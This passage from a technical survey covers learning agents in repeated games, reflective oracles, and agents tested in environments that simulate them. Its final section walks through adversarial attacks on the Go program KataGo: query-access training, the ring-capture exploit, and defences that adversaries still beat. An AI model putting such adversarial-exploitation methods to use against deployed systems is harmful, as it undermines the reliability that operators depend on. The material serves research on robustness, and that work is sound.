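If both players try this, neither ever chooses. As Wyeth and colleagues point out, the first player runs the second's program, which runs the first's, and so on without end. Game theorists usually avoid the regress by assuming a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a single round of matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to toss fair coins. But the assumption doesn't explain why a player who only has beliefs about the opponent would play that way. If an opponent at rock-paper-scissors has usually chosen rock, for example, a player has good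 reason to choose paper instead of randomising.

### A grain of truth

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer gave a condition in 1993 under which such players still end up near an equilibrium. In their model, the players repeat one game forever, observe each other's actions and know their own payoffs, but not necessarily anyone else's. Each begins with a prior over the others' strategies and plays a best response to it. The condition, called a grain of truth, is that each prior gives positive probability to the strategies the other players actually follow. If it holds, for any ε above 0, play eventually comes close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy.

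The reason is the convergence of forecasts described in the first section. With a grain of truth, each player's forecasts of future play become accurate. Each player already acts optimally given those forecasts, so nobody can gain much by changing strategy. Forecasts about moves that nobody makes may stay wrong.

The condition is hard to meet because players' strategies are themselves best responses to their beliefs. The class of strategies must therefore contain a best response to beliefs that give every strategy in the class positive probability. A class consisting of a single equilibrium meets this requirement trivially, but its players have nothing to learn. The class of all strategies fails because it is uncountable, so no prior can give every member positive probability. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class that meets the requirement.

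Kalai and Lehrer give a small example using the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players get 0.6 if they both cooperate and 0.2 if they both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The class contains every strategy that cooperates until some fixed round or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defects for ever. It includes "always defect" and also "cooperate until betrayed", which has no fixed round. Once either player has defected, every opponent in the class defects for ever, so the best response is to do the same. Before that, the player only has to decide when, if ever, to defect first. Therefore, whatever the player's beliefs over the class, some strategy in the class is a best response.

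Leike and colleagues note that adding tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last action, breaks this property. The table shows how this happens for a player who has a discount factor of 0.8 and thinks two opponents are equally likely.

| Possible opponents | Value of cooperating first | Value of defecting first |
|---|---|---|
| "Always defect" or "cooperate until betrayed" | 0.380 | 0.280 |
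| "Always defect" or tit-for-tat | 0.380 | 0.392 |

In the first row, the best strategy is "cooperate until betrayed", which is in the class. In the second row, the player should defect once and then cooperate forever if the opponent cooperated in the first round. Tit-for-tat punishes the defection only once, so the player can return to cooperation. But no strategy in the enlarged class starts by defecting and cooperates later. If we add this strategy, the best response to some beliefs over the new class may again lie outside it.

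### Why large classes fail

Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, proves that the difficulty is general. Suppose that each player has a set of "conventional" strategies, such as those that programs of limited length can carry out. Ideally, the players would learn to predict each other whenever both use conventional strategies, and each would have a conventional best response. Nachbar shows that no beliefs meet both goals for both players if neither has a weakly dominant strategy, the players are impatient enough and the conventional sets are neutral. In matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and some other games, the result holds however patient the players are.

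A neutral set does not depend on the payoffs, is symmetric across players and across actions, and does not shrink when a player gets more actions. It also includes trivial variants of its members, such as a strategy with two actions swapped. For every strategy that randomises, it includes a deterministic one that only takes actions the randomising strategy might take.

The proof for matching pennies resembles the exclusion proof. Suppose s is any deterministic conventional strategy. By neutrality, the opponent has a conventional strategy that beats s in every round. A player who could learn to predict this opponent would eventually stop following s, since even a coin toss would win half the rounds. So s is not a best response to the player's beliefs. Randomised strategies fail too, because if one is a best response, so is every deterministic strategy it might produce. At least one of those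 is conventional, and so cannot be a best response.

For example, if the conventional strategies are those that use no memory, a player has to count a memoryless opponent's past actions to exploit it, which requires memory. Nachbar claims only that cautious beliefs cannot guarantee successful prediction, not that prediction is likely to fail.

Wyeth and colleagues restate this theorem and a result from a 2005 paper by Nachbar as four properties that no class of strategies can have together. The combined result applies to repeated games that have no weakly dominant actions and in which choosing second is better than choosing first when neither player can randomize.

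- Learnability: each player learns to predict the other's actions.
- Caution and symmetry: the class remains the same under simple changes, such as renaming the actions.
- Purity: for some fixed ε above 0, every randomised strategy in the class has a deterministic counterpart in the class, whose action it always takes with probability greater than ε.
- Consistency: each player always has an ε-best response in the class.

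Dean Foster and Peyton Young found a different obstacle in games where players are uncertain about each other's payoffs. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) shows that in some of these games, no learning rule enables perfectly rational players to predict each other, even approximately. The forecast probability of an action differs substantially from the true one for a positive fraction of the time.

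Matching pennies again shows why. Suppose we add a small random number, drawn from a continuous distribution, to each payoff. A rational player randomises only if both actions have exactly the same expected value, which now has probability zero, so the players act deterministically. If they learned to predict each other, the one who was about to lose would switch, and the other's prediction would be wrong.

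A third result is that some computable strategies have no computable best response. Nachbar and Zame prove this in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* (1996) for many discounted repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma. If players are instead limited to finite automata, which are programs with a fixed amount of memory, every strategy has a best response that an automaton can play, but there may be no automaton that can find it.

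*Discounted Repeated Games Having Computable Strategies with No Computable Best Response* (2022) objects that a rational player would not use such a strategy unless it belonged to a subgame-perfect equilibrium, where every strategy remains optimal even after unexpected moves. Dargaj and Simonsen (2023) give necessary and sufficient conditions for such strategies to exist when players care about their long-run average payoff instead of a discounted one. With computable discounting, the obstacle affects only exact best responses. Leike and Hutter's theorem, described earlier, implies that for every ε > 0, a player facing a known computable opponent has a computable response within ε of the best.

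### An oracle that may randomise

Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015 so that players could reason about each other without an endless regress. A query to such an oracle consists of a program T, an input x and a fraction p between 0 and 1. T may toss coins and may itself query the oracle. Roughly, the query is whether T outputs 1 on x with probability greater than p. Leike and colleagues impose two conditions:

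1. If T outputs 1 on x with probability greater than p, the oracle returns 1.
2. If T outputs 0 on x with probability greater than 1 − p, the oracle returns 0.

In all other cases, the oracle may return either answer or choose at random, with a fixed probability for each query. If T always halts, the only such case is when p is exactly the probability that T outputs 1. If T sometimes runs forever, there is a range of such values of p. For example, if T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never halts, the oracle must return 1 when p is below 0.3 and 0 when p is above 0.5, but may return either answer or randomize when p is from 0.3 to 0.5.

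Suppose a program queries the oracle about itself with p = 1/2, to find out whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0, and then outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer. (A standard theorem allows programs to refer to their own code.) If the oracle returns 1 with probability a, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − a.

| Probability that the oracle returns 1 | Probability that the program outputs 1 | Answer that the conditions require |
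|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Any |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only the middle row is consistent. In the second row, for example, the oracle must return 1 with certainty, but by assumption it does so only 30% of the time. Every reflective oracle therefore answers this query with a fair coin toss. If the program used p = 0.3 instead, the only consistent oracle would return 1 with probability 0.7, and the program would output 1 with probability exactly 0.3.

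A fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of answers is consistent for all programs at once. The proof depends on allowing random answers at ties. The previous section's extended threshold environment had no ratifiable policy because it always settled ties in favour of button 1. If it settled them with a fair coin, an agent that tossed a fair coin would have no reason to change.

### A class that contains its own mixture and its own best players

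The class that solves the grain-of-truth problem consists of everything that programs with a fixed reflective oracle can compute. Forming a mixture over all programs is usually difficult because some never halt. Wyeth and colleagues use a slightly stricter oracle, which has a single cutoff for each T and x and returns 1 for every p below the cutoff and 0 for every p above it. They take the cutoff as the probability that T outputs 1, which assigns any probability of never halting to one output or the other. In the earlier example, the cutoff could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5. A program can search for the cutoff by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it, and ten queries locate it to within about 0.001. The search never runs T, so it works whether or not T halts.

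A program with the oracle can therefore list all programs, estimate each one's completed forecast and average the forecasts by weight. The result is the forecast of a program with the oracle, so the mixture belongs to its own class. If the weights can only be approximated from below, as with Solomonoff's, the program also has to query the oracle about its own forecasts. The resulting forecaster gives every run at least as much probability as the weighted sum does. Unlike with Solomonoff's mixture, the next-step forecasts also belong to the class.

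To choose between two actions, a program with the oracle can look ahead and estimate the value of each to any precision. Estimates alone cannot settle an exact tie, but the oracle can. Leike and colleagues construct a program that outputs 1 with probability

(V(L) − V(R) + 1) / 2

where V(L) and V(R) are the best values available after pressing L and R. If these are 0.8 and 0.5, the probability is 0.65. The agent queries the oracle about this program with p = 1/2 and presses L if the answer is 1, and R otherwise. It always presses the better button. In a tie, the oracle may answer at random, but then either button is optimal. With more than two actions, the agent compares them in pairs.

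Every environment in the class, as well as the mixture, therefore has an optimal policy that a program with the oracle can follow. The same construction works for several players. In any computable game, programs that refer to each other can all play best responses to one another, which gives a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

### Which step of the diagonal argument fails

The exclusion theorem still applies to these agents. If a deterministic program with the oracle were Bayes-optimal for a mixture over the whole class, the class would also contain its diagonal environment, contradicting the theorem. So the Bayes-optimal policies that the oracle makes computable must randomise after some histories. Deterministic optimal policies also exist, but Leike and colleagues note that programs with the oracle typically cannot compute them.

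When an agent randomises in this way, an environment can no longer deterministically reward the opposite action. It can query the oracle for which button the agent is more likely to press, but if the two are exactly equally likely, the answer may be random. No program with the oracle can always recognise such a tie and settle it the same way. If one could, the agent's threshold environment from the previous section would be in the class, which the exclusion theorem also rules out.

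A program with the oracle can still run a weaker version, which rewards button 0 if the oracle answers that the agent is more likely to press 1, and rewards button 1 otherwise. Suppose this is the agent's only hypothesis and it presses a button once. If the oracle gives the first answer with probability a, button 0 is rewarded with probability a and button 1 with probability 1 − a. If a were above 1/2, the agent would certainly press 0, so the oracle would always have to give the other answer, making a equal to 0. If a were below 1/2, the agent would certainly press 1, making a equal to 1. Both cases are contradictory, so a is 1/2, the agent presses each button half the time, and no policy would do better.

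Putnam's recipe, which defeats any computable predictor, fails here for the same reason. A program can query the oracle for the bit that the mixture considers less likely, print it and repeat. This program is in the class and has some weight w, so by the loss bound in the first section the mixture must learn to predict it. Whenever the mixture's probabilities are not exactly equal, the program prints the less likely bit with certainty, and the mixture incurs more than one bit of loss. On average, this can happen at most log₂(1/w) times. For a program with weight 2^(−100), that is an average of at most 100 times over an infinite run. After that, the mixture gives each bit a probability of exactly 1/2, and the program's output comes closer and closer to fair coin tosses, which the mixture predicts as well as any predictor could.

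### Why the oracle can be approximated but not computed

Leike and colleagues prove that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable. Their algorithm uses a numbered list of all possible queries. At stage k, it considers rough answers to the first k queries, with each probability rounded to a multiple of 2^(−k). At stage 2, for example, there are two queries with five possible values each, or 25 combinations. To test a combination, the algorithm runs each program in those queries for k steps, using the rough answers and allowing for the rounding error, and checks the two conditions. This takes finite time.

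If a combination passes, the algorithm looks for a more precise one that agrees with it and also covers the next query. If there is none, it goes back and tries a different combination. A true reflective oracle, suitably rounded, passes at every stage, so the search can always continue. Each stage has only finitely many combinations, so the algorithm returns to it only finitely often, and the answers eventually settle. For the program that does the opposite of the oracle's answer, every value except 1/2 fails as soon as k is large enough for the program to finish. In general, there is no way to tell whether a later stage will overturn the current answers.

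No reflective oracle is computable. If a program could calculate the oracle's answer probabilities to within 1/3, the contrary program could use that calculation instead of querying the oracle. The contrary program would then be deterministic, so the oracle would have to predict its output with certainty, but the program would output the opposite of the prediction.

The limit-computable oracle cannot decide which programs halt either. A halting oracle can compute anything limit computable, including this reflective oracle's answer probabilities. If the reflective oracle could decide halting, the contrary program could use it to calculate those probabilities, which leads to the same contradiction. Randomising the answers removes enough information to prevent this. Some other reflective oracles are not limit computable, because their unconstrained answers about programs that never halt can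 follow any pattern.

With the limit-computable oracle, the probabilities of an exactly optimal policy are limit computable too. The best known bound for exactly optimal AIXI is one level higher, because AIXI has no comparable way to break ties.

### What Bayesian players achieve with a shared oracle

The 2016 paper stated that its class immediately satisfied Kalai and Lehrer's conditions, as long as all the players knew the game and knew that the others were Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote that paper, write that it didn't prove this or construct the class of strategies it needed, and that players don't have to know that the others are Bayesian. They supply the missing class and proof. They also extend reflective oracles to more than two symbols, so that players can have different sets of actions. In any computable repeated game, play almost surely approaches an ε-Nash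 equilibrium if each player's belief about every opponent is the mixture over this class. In matching pennies with very impatient players, both end up choosing heads or tails with nearly equal probability.

Purity is the one of Nachbar's four properties that the class lacks. Consider a strategy that, at step t, queries the oracle about the t-th program in a list and does the opposite of the answer. If that program is a deterministic strategy, the two act differently at step t. The list includes every deterministic strategy in the class, so each one eventually takes an action that the querying strategy would never take. Here the diagonal construction makes the solution possible, because it produces a randomised strategy with no deterministic counterpart in the class.

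Wyeth and colleagues give two replies to Foster and Young. First, their class is countable, so it does not allow perturbing payoffs by arbitrary real numbers. Second, the oracle can make two actions exactly equal in value, because its choices about programs that never halt affect the mixture's probabilities. The first reply limits their result to payoffs that are computable with a given oracle. There are only countably many of these, so they have probability zero under any continuous distribution. The two results therefore concern different payoffs, and neither refutes the other.

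If the players don't know the game, a grain of truth is not enough. Leike and colleagues describe two Bayesian players in matching pennies whose dogmatic priors keep each to a fixed routine. The first repeats 0, 0, 1 and wins two thirds of the rounds. The second always plays 0 and wins the remaining third. Either player could do better with a different routine, but neither ever tries one.

Thompson sampling avoids this. A player who uses it draws one environment at random from the posterior, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. Players then explore enough that, in any computable game, the probability that each is playing an ε-best response tends to 1. Such strategies can be limit computable, and the players need not know at first that other players exist.

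All these results require every player to use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for people in general, but suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind.

### The reflective universal inductor

If a program has some probability of never halting, a reflective oracle reassigns that probability to real outputs without regard to simplicity. Meulemans and colleagues therefore propose a different oracle, which answers queries about a single mixture instead of about individual programs. The mixture, which they call the reflective universal inductor, averages over programs that can query this same oracle. The oracle returns 1 if the mixture's probability for a given next bit is greater than a threshold p, returns 0 if it is less than p, and may randomise if the two are equal. Meulemans and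 colleagues prove that such an oracle exists, though it may not be unique.

Suppose programs with a tenth of the posterior weight never output another bit, while the rest together contribute 0.5 to the probability of a 1 and 0.4 to that of a 0. A reflective oracle could assign a 1 any probability from 0.5 to 0.6. The inductor keeps it at 0.5 and leaves the remaining tenth unassigned, as Solomonoff's predictor does.

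In exchange, all agents that use the oracle must share one prior, whereas a reflective oracle lets each agent have its own. A program must also set a limit on its number of queries before producing each bit, without consulting the oracle. Agents therefore can't plan exactly over an infinite future, but they can plan a growing number of steps ahead with shrinking error.

Like joint AIXI, these agents predict their own actions as well as their percepts, but their hypothesis class contains worlds in which several such agents interact. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agents converge to what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent is nearly optimal by its own beliefs and those beliefs match what actually happens. This is not always a Nash equilibrium, because an agent may treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. Two identical agents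 in a prisoner's dilemma may therefore both cooperate. Convergence requires the growing horizon. Meulemans and colleagues construct a prior and an environment for which agents that always plan the same number of steps ahead never learn to act optimally by their own beliefs.

### Replacing the oracle with a program

A real agent could run the search for a limit-computable oracle up to some stage and use the answers it has by then. Two players would have to stop at the same stage and number the queries the same way, or they would no longer share an oracle.

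Such an agent is again an ordinary program, so another program can run the same search to the same stage. The answers at that stage are exact fractions, so an environment can recognise a tie and break it the same way every time. No program with a true reflective oracle can always do this. The limits from the previous section therefore apply to the agent, whether its random numbers come from a known seed or from private coin flips. Running the search longer improves the agent's answers, but each new version of the agent has its own computable diagonal environment.

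## Tests of learning agents in environments that simulate them

Researchers have tested several kinds of agent against programs that simulate or model them. The diagonal argument determines the result if the simulator has the agent's exact program, the same random numbers and enough computing time, and nobody edits the agent afterwards. A test under these conditions can only confirm that the software works. Most of the experiments relax at least one condition, so their results do not follow from the argument.

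### Copies with altered experience

Alexander and colleagues wrote a library of 25 extended environments. Simulating the agent on the whole history at every step proved too slow, so the environments train a copy of the agent alongside the real one. This worked for 23 of the original 25. It failed for an environment that compares the agent with a copy that has experienced the same history backwards, because each new step belongs at the start of the reversed history and the environment would have to train a copy from scratch every time.

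The agents may explore at random, but the agent and its copy read their random numbers from the same list, so copies with the same training always act alike. In the environment called IgnoreRewards, each step goes as follows:

1. The environment finds out which action the copy would take.
2. It pays the agent 1 for taking the same action and −1 for taking a different one.
3. It trains the copy on the agent's action, but with a reward of 0.

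The copy therefore acts as the agent would if its past actions had never brought a reward or penalty. Every environment also has an "opposite", which multiplies all rewards by −1. The opposite of IgnoreRewards rewards the agent for choosing a different action from the copy, as μ_π does. The same is true of the opposites of environments in which the copy learns at half the agent's rate or remembers only the last few steps.

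In all of these tests, the environment changes something about its copy of the agent. If it left the copy unchanged, every agent would get the same score, as in the extended counterpart of μ_π.

An agent can win if the environment alters the copy. Simple, one of the test agents, takes the first action that has never led to a negative reward after the current observation. In the opposite of IgnoreRewards, Simple and its copy both begin with action 0, and Simple loses 1. The copy is trained with a reward of 0 instead, so it chooses action 0 again. Simple switches to action 1 and earns 1 at every later step.

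Alexander and colleagues ran each agent for 100,000 steps in every environment and its opposite, with five random seeds. Q-learning keeps a table of estimated values for each action, and DQN replaces the table with a neural network. A2C and PPO use neural networks that adjust the probabilities of actions directly. The last column is for a modified version of each agent, the "reality check", described below.

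| Agent | Average score | Score with reality check |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Simple | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Q-learning | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| DQN | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| A2C | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| PPO | 0.07 | 0.33 |

The crude Simple agent scores highest, which Alexander and colleagues attribute to the library's lack of sophistication. They also warn against ranking the four standard learners by these scores, because each ran with only one group of settings.

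All four standard learners did badly in one environment, Tempting Button. A button is present a quarter of the time, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for pressing it and −1 for not pressing it. When there is no button, the agent's action has no effect. The environment instead checks whether its copy of the agent would press a button if there were one, and gives a reward of −1 if so and 1 if not. An agent that would press with probability q earns 0.5 − q per step on average, so it should never press. But a learner that considers only its actual actions finds that pressing always earns more. Q-learning, DQN and A2C averaged between −0.45 and −0.50, close to the worst possible result. PPO averaged −0.24, which corresponds to pressing about 74% of the time.

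### The reality check

The reality check makes an agent compare the actions in its history with those it would have chosen. If they all match, it acts as before; otherwise, it repeats its first action forever. The actions in an agent's real history always match, so the change affects only copies that receive a history the agent would never have produced.

In IgnoreRewards, the copy soon receives such a history, because the agent's actions respond to rewards that the copy never sees. The copy then freezes, and the environment starts rewarding a single fixed action, which any ordinary learner can discover. Alexander and colleagues found that the check also improved DQN and PPO in tests that combined two of their environments with CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. They regard checking one's own past actions as a form of self-reflection. But the learner still handles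 its real history as before, and it scores higher because its frozen copy makes the environment simpler. Alexander and colleagues concede that someone could design an environment that punishes freezing, though they consider it contrived.

An agent with the reality check still earns no reward in the diagonal environment built from its own program, because its real history always passes the check. However, the check makes that environment much easier for other policies. If the agent's first action is 0, a policy that always chooses 1 fails the check immediately. The program stored in the environment then keeps choosing 0, and the policy earns every reward.

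### Newcomb's problem with shared random numbers

The library also includes Newcomb's problem. The transparent box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the copy takes only the opaque box. Alexander and colleagues report that standard learners quickly learn to take only the opaque box. By contrast, Bell and colleagues' theorem implies that if a learner settles on a choice in such a problem, that choice must be to take both boxes.

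The difference arises because the library's copy has the same training and reads the same random numbers as the agent, so it predicts even the agent's random exploration correctly. Taking one box therefore always pays $1,000,000 and taking both always pays $1,000, as in an ordinary environment with two buttons. In Bell and colleagues' version, the predictor uses only the agent's probabilities, so the prediction does not change when the agent deviates at random, and taking both boxes pays more.

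### Hibbard's contest between predictors and evaders

In another environment in the library, the agent plays against a copy of itself in a game that Hibbard proposed in *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* (2008). The game is a repeated form of matching pennies in which a predictor tries to match an evader's next bit, and each side sees the other's earlier outputs.

Hibbard proves that for any computable, increasing function f, a single predictor eventually wins every round against any evader that, from some round on, produces its nth bit within f(n) computing steps. After n rounds, the predictor runs every evader program of at most n bits on the predictor's past outputs, for up to f(n + 1) steps each. It keeps the programs that reproduce the evader's past bits and outputs the next bit of the first one on a fixed list. From some round on, the evader's own program is always among those kept.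 After that, as with Podnieks's predictor, each program ahead of it on the list can cause at most one more wrong prediction. Flipping this predictor's outputs gives an evader that eventually beats every predictor that meets the same time limit.

The winner needs far more computing time than its opponents. After 40 rounds, it may have to run about two trillion programs. The winner cannot itself meet the limit f. If it did, an evader that flips its outputs would also meet f, ignoring the negligible time the flip takes. Each would then eventually have to win every round against the other, which is impossible.

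Hibbard also ran the game with programs that learned their opponent's behaviour using small lookup tables. Both sides usually started with tables of equal size. Winning a round enlarged a player's table and losing shrank it, and occasional random moves kept the runs from repeating. Hibbard describes the outcomes without giving win rates.

| Limits on the players | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
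| One side has enough time to simulate every possible opponent | That side wins every round from some point on | Proof |
| One side tosses a fair coin | Each side wins half the rounds on average | Proof |
| One side uses a pseudorandom generator, and the other has enough extra computing time | The side with more time wins every round from some point on | Proof |
| Both use lookup tables, with few random moves | One side usually gains all the table space and keeps it | Experiment |
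| Both use lookup tables, with frequent random moves | Neither side can keep all the space | Experiment |

The experiments' results depend on the settings. Hibbard notes in code comments in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that frequent random moves let the loser recover, and that no side can take everything if the total table space grows too fast. The printed settings cover at most five past rounds, and random moves occur about once in 100 games.

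Neither player in the table experiments has the other's program. Each has only the record of play and continues to learn, so the diagonal argument doesn't determine who will win. The evader in Hibbard's proof also starts without its opponent's program, but it has enough time to find one that behaves the same way. It may lose some early rounds, whereas μ_π denies π every reward from the first step.

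In *Anti-Predictable Sequences*, Zhu and Kinzel come closer to the original construction. They use a simple neural network to illustrate a sequence like Legg's, which inverts the predictor's guesses. They also show that for any sequence the network predicts well, there is another, no more complicated, that it predicts equally badly, getting 30% right if it got 70% right on the first. One can produce the second sequence by running the network and printing its guess wherever it was wrong on the first, and the opposite bit everywhere else.

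Hibbard later proposed measuring a player's intelligence by the opponents it defeats. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021) treats this as measuring how fast those opponents' running times grow, and surveys several ways to compare the growth rates.

### Infra-Bayesian agents and Newcomb's problem

In experiments from May 2026, Aryal and colleagues used a smaller version of Newcomb's problem. The transparent box contains $1, and the opaque box contains $10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box. The agent chooses the probability p with which it will take one box. The predictor reads p and, if its accuracy is α, predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + 1 − α. The agent's expected payoff is therefore

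10 · [p(2α − 1) + 1 − α] + 1 − p

The average reward rises with p, the probability of taking one box, if the prediction accuracy α is above 0.55, and falls with p if α is below 0.55. With 90% accuracy, always taking one box earns $9 on average and always taking both earns $2. The agent evaluated a range of policies and consistently chose the best one, and its average reward over 1,000 episodes matched the optimum.

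The infra-Bayesian agent was compared with the choice that causal decision theory recommends, not with another learning agent. An agent that follows this theory takes both boxes however accurate the predictor is, so it earns $1 against a perfect predictor when it could have earned $10. The infra-Bayesian agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had no set of possible environments over which to take a worst case. Any agent that compared whole policies using the same formula would have chosen equally well.

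The predictor receives the agent's current probabilities each time, so it responds to any change in policy. It does not have the agent's program or its random numbers. The agent earns reward by acting as predicted, whereas in the diagonal environment and Death in Damascus it earns reward by acting differently from the prediction.

Aryal and colleagues compared their agent with other learners on a problem that involves no predictor. One of two buttons gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a "risky" world, the better button also has a small chance of causing a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky and planned for the worse case. The Bayesian agents started with a definite probability, which was sometimes badly wrong. Some always took the action with the highest expected reward, and others used Thompson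 sampling. The shortfall in the table is relative to the best policy for someone who knew the true world.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior probability of a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 |
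| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than Bayesian agents with a badly wrong prior, but no better than a Bayesian agent with an accurate one. When nearly all worlds were safe, its caution made its median shortfall about 100 times the Bayesian agent's. The world in this test does not respond to the agent's policy, so the results are about the effects of mistaken priors, not of being simulated.

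### Attacks on KataGo

KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any human, combines a neural network with a tree search. The network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the search explores the moves that might follow. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against a fixed version of KataGo. The adversary could submit any position to KataGo's network and receive its output, but had no access to the network's weights. Whenever the adversary's search reached KataGo's turn, it drew a move from KataGo's network.

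This method models KataGo as playing without search. Wang and colleagues also tried an exact model, which runs KataGo's full search at each of its turns. This multiplies the adversary's computation by the amount of search KataGo does per move, so it was impractical when KataGo searched heavily. The exact model did help when KataGo searched lightly. An early adversary won by getting KataGo to end the game too soon. When KataGo used eight search steps per move, this adversary won 88% of games with the exact model and 15% with the model without search.

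After KataGo was patched with a rule against passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games against it. Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the patched version. The new adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. Using only the model that takes less computation, it won 97% of games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 search steps per move, a level well beyond the best human players. When KataGo searched ten million steps per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. It otherwise plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs.

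The adversary played against a fixed KataGo network and could compute the network's move probabilities, but it did not have KataGo's random numbers and could not predict its search exactly. Once someone has found the weakness, exploiting it does not require a copy of KataGo. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a strong KataGo bot without computer help. Similarly, the alternating box in the earlier example defeats the greedy learner without containing its program.

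The diagonal argument does not guarantee that such an attack exists. Unlike the players in matching pennies, Go players move in turn and see the whole board, so perfect play needs no randomness. A program that played perfectly would always get at least the best result its side can force, even against an opponent that had its exact code. KataGo loses these games because its play has flaws, which further training could in principle remove.

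### What the defences achieved

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games in positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the old adversary won none of 50 games against the updated network, even when KataGo used only 32 search steps per move. KataGo had changed since the adversary trained against it. Similarly, an edited program can earn rewards in the diagonal environment of its earlier version. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary against the newer networks, increasing its total training by about half. Its win rate recovered to 47% against KataGo at 4,096 search steps per move, and it still used a form of the ring attack.

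In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo that had more of this training, and tried two further defences. The first alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training a new adversary against the result. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, to test whether the original design caused the weakness. New adversaries beat all the defended programs, and ring attacks also beat the vision transformer. The table gives results for the other two defences.

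| Defended program | Attack | Victim's search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Induces KataGo to give away two stones, after which the rules forbid it to recapture | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, by the last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
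| After nine rounds | Ring, by a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |

During the nine rounds, each new version of KataGo beat the adversary it trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 search steps, and usually beat the earlier adversaries too. The new versions still failed against small variations of the ring that are no harder for human players to handle. The separately trained adversary used less than 5% as much computation as the program it defeated.

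The defences made attacks require more computation. The program from the ninth round was harder to beat at high levels of search than the original KataGo, and raising its search from 256 to 1,024 steps per move slightly more than quadrupled the computation needed to train a successful adversary. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, because KataGo learns mostly by playing against itself and so rarely meets an opponent that plays differently.
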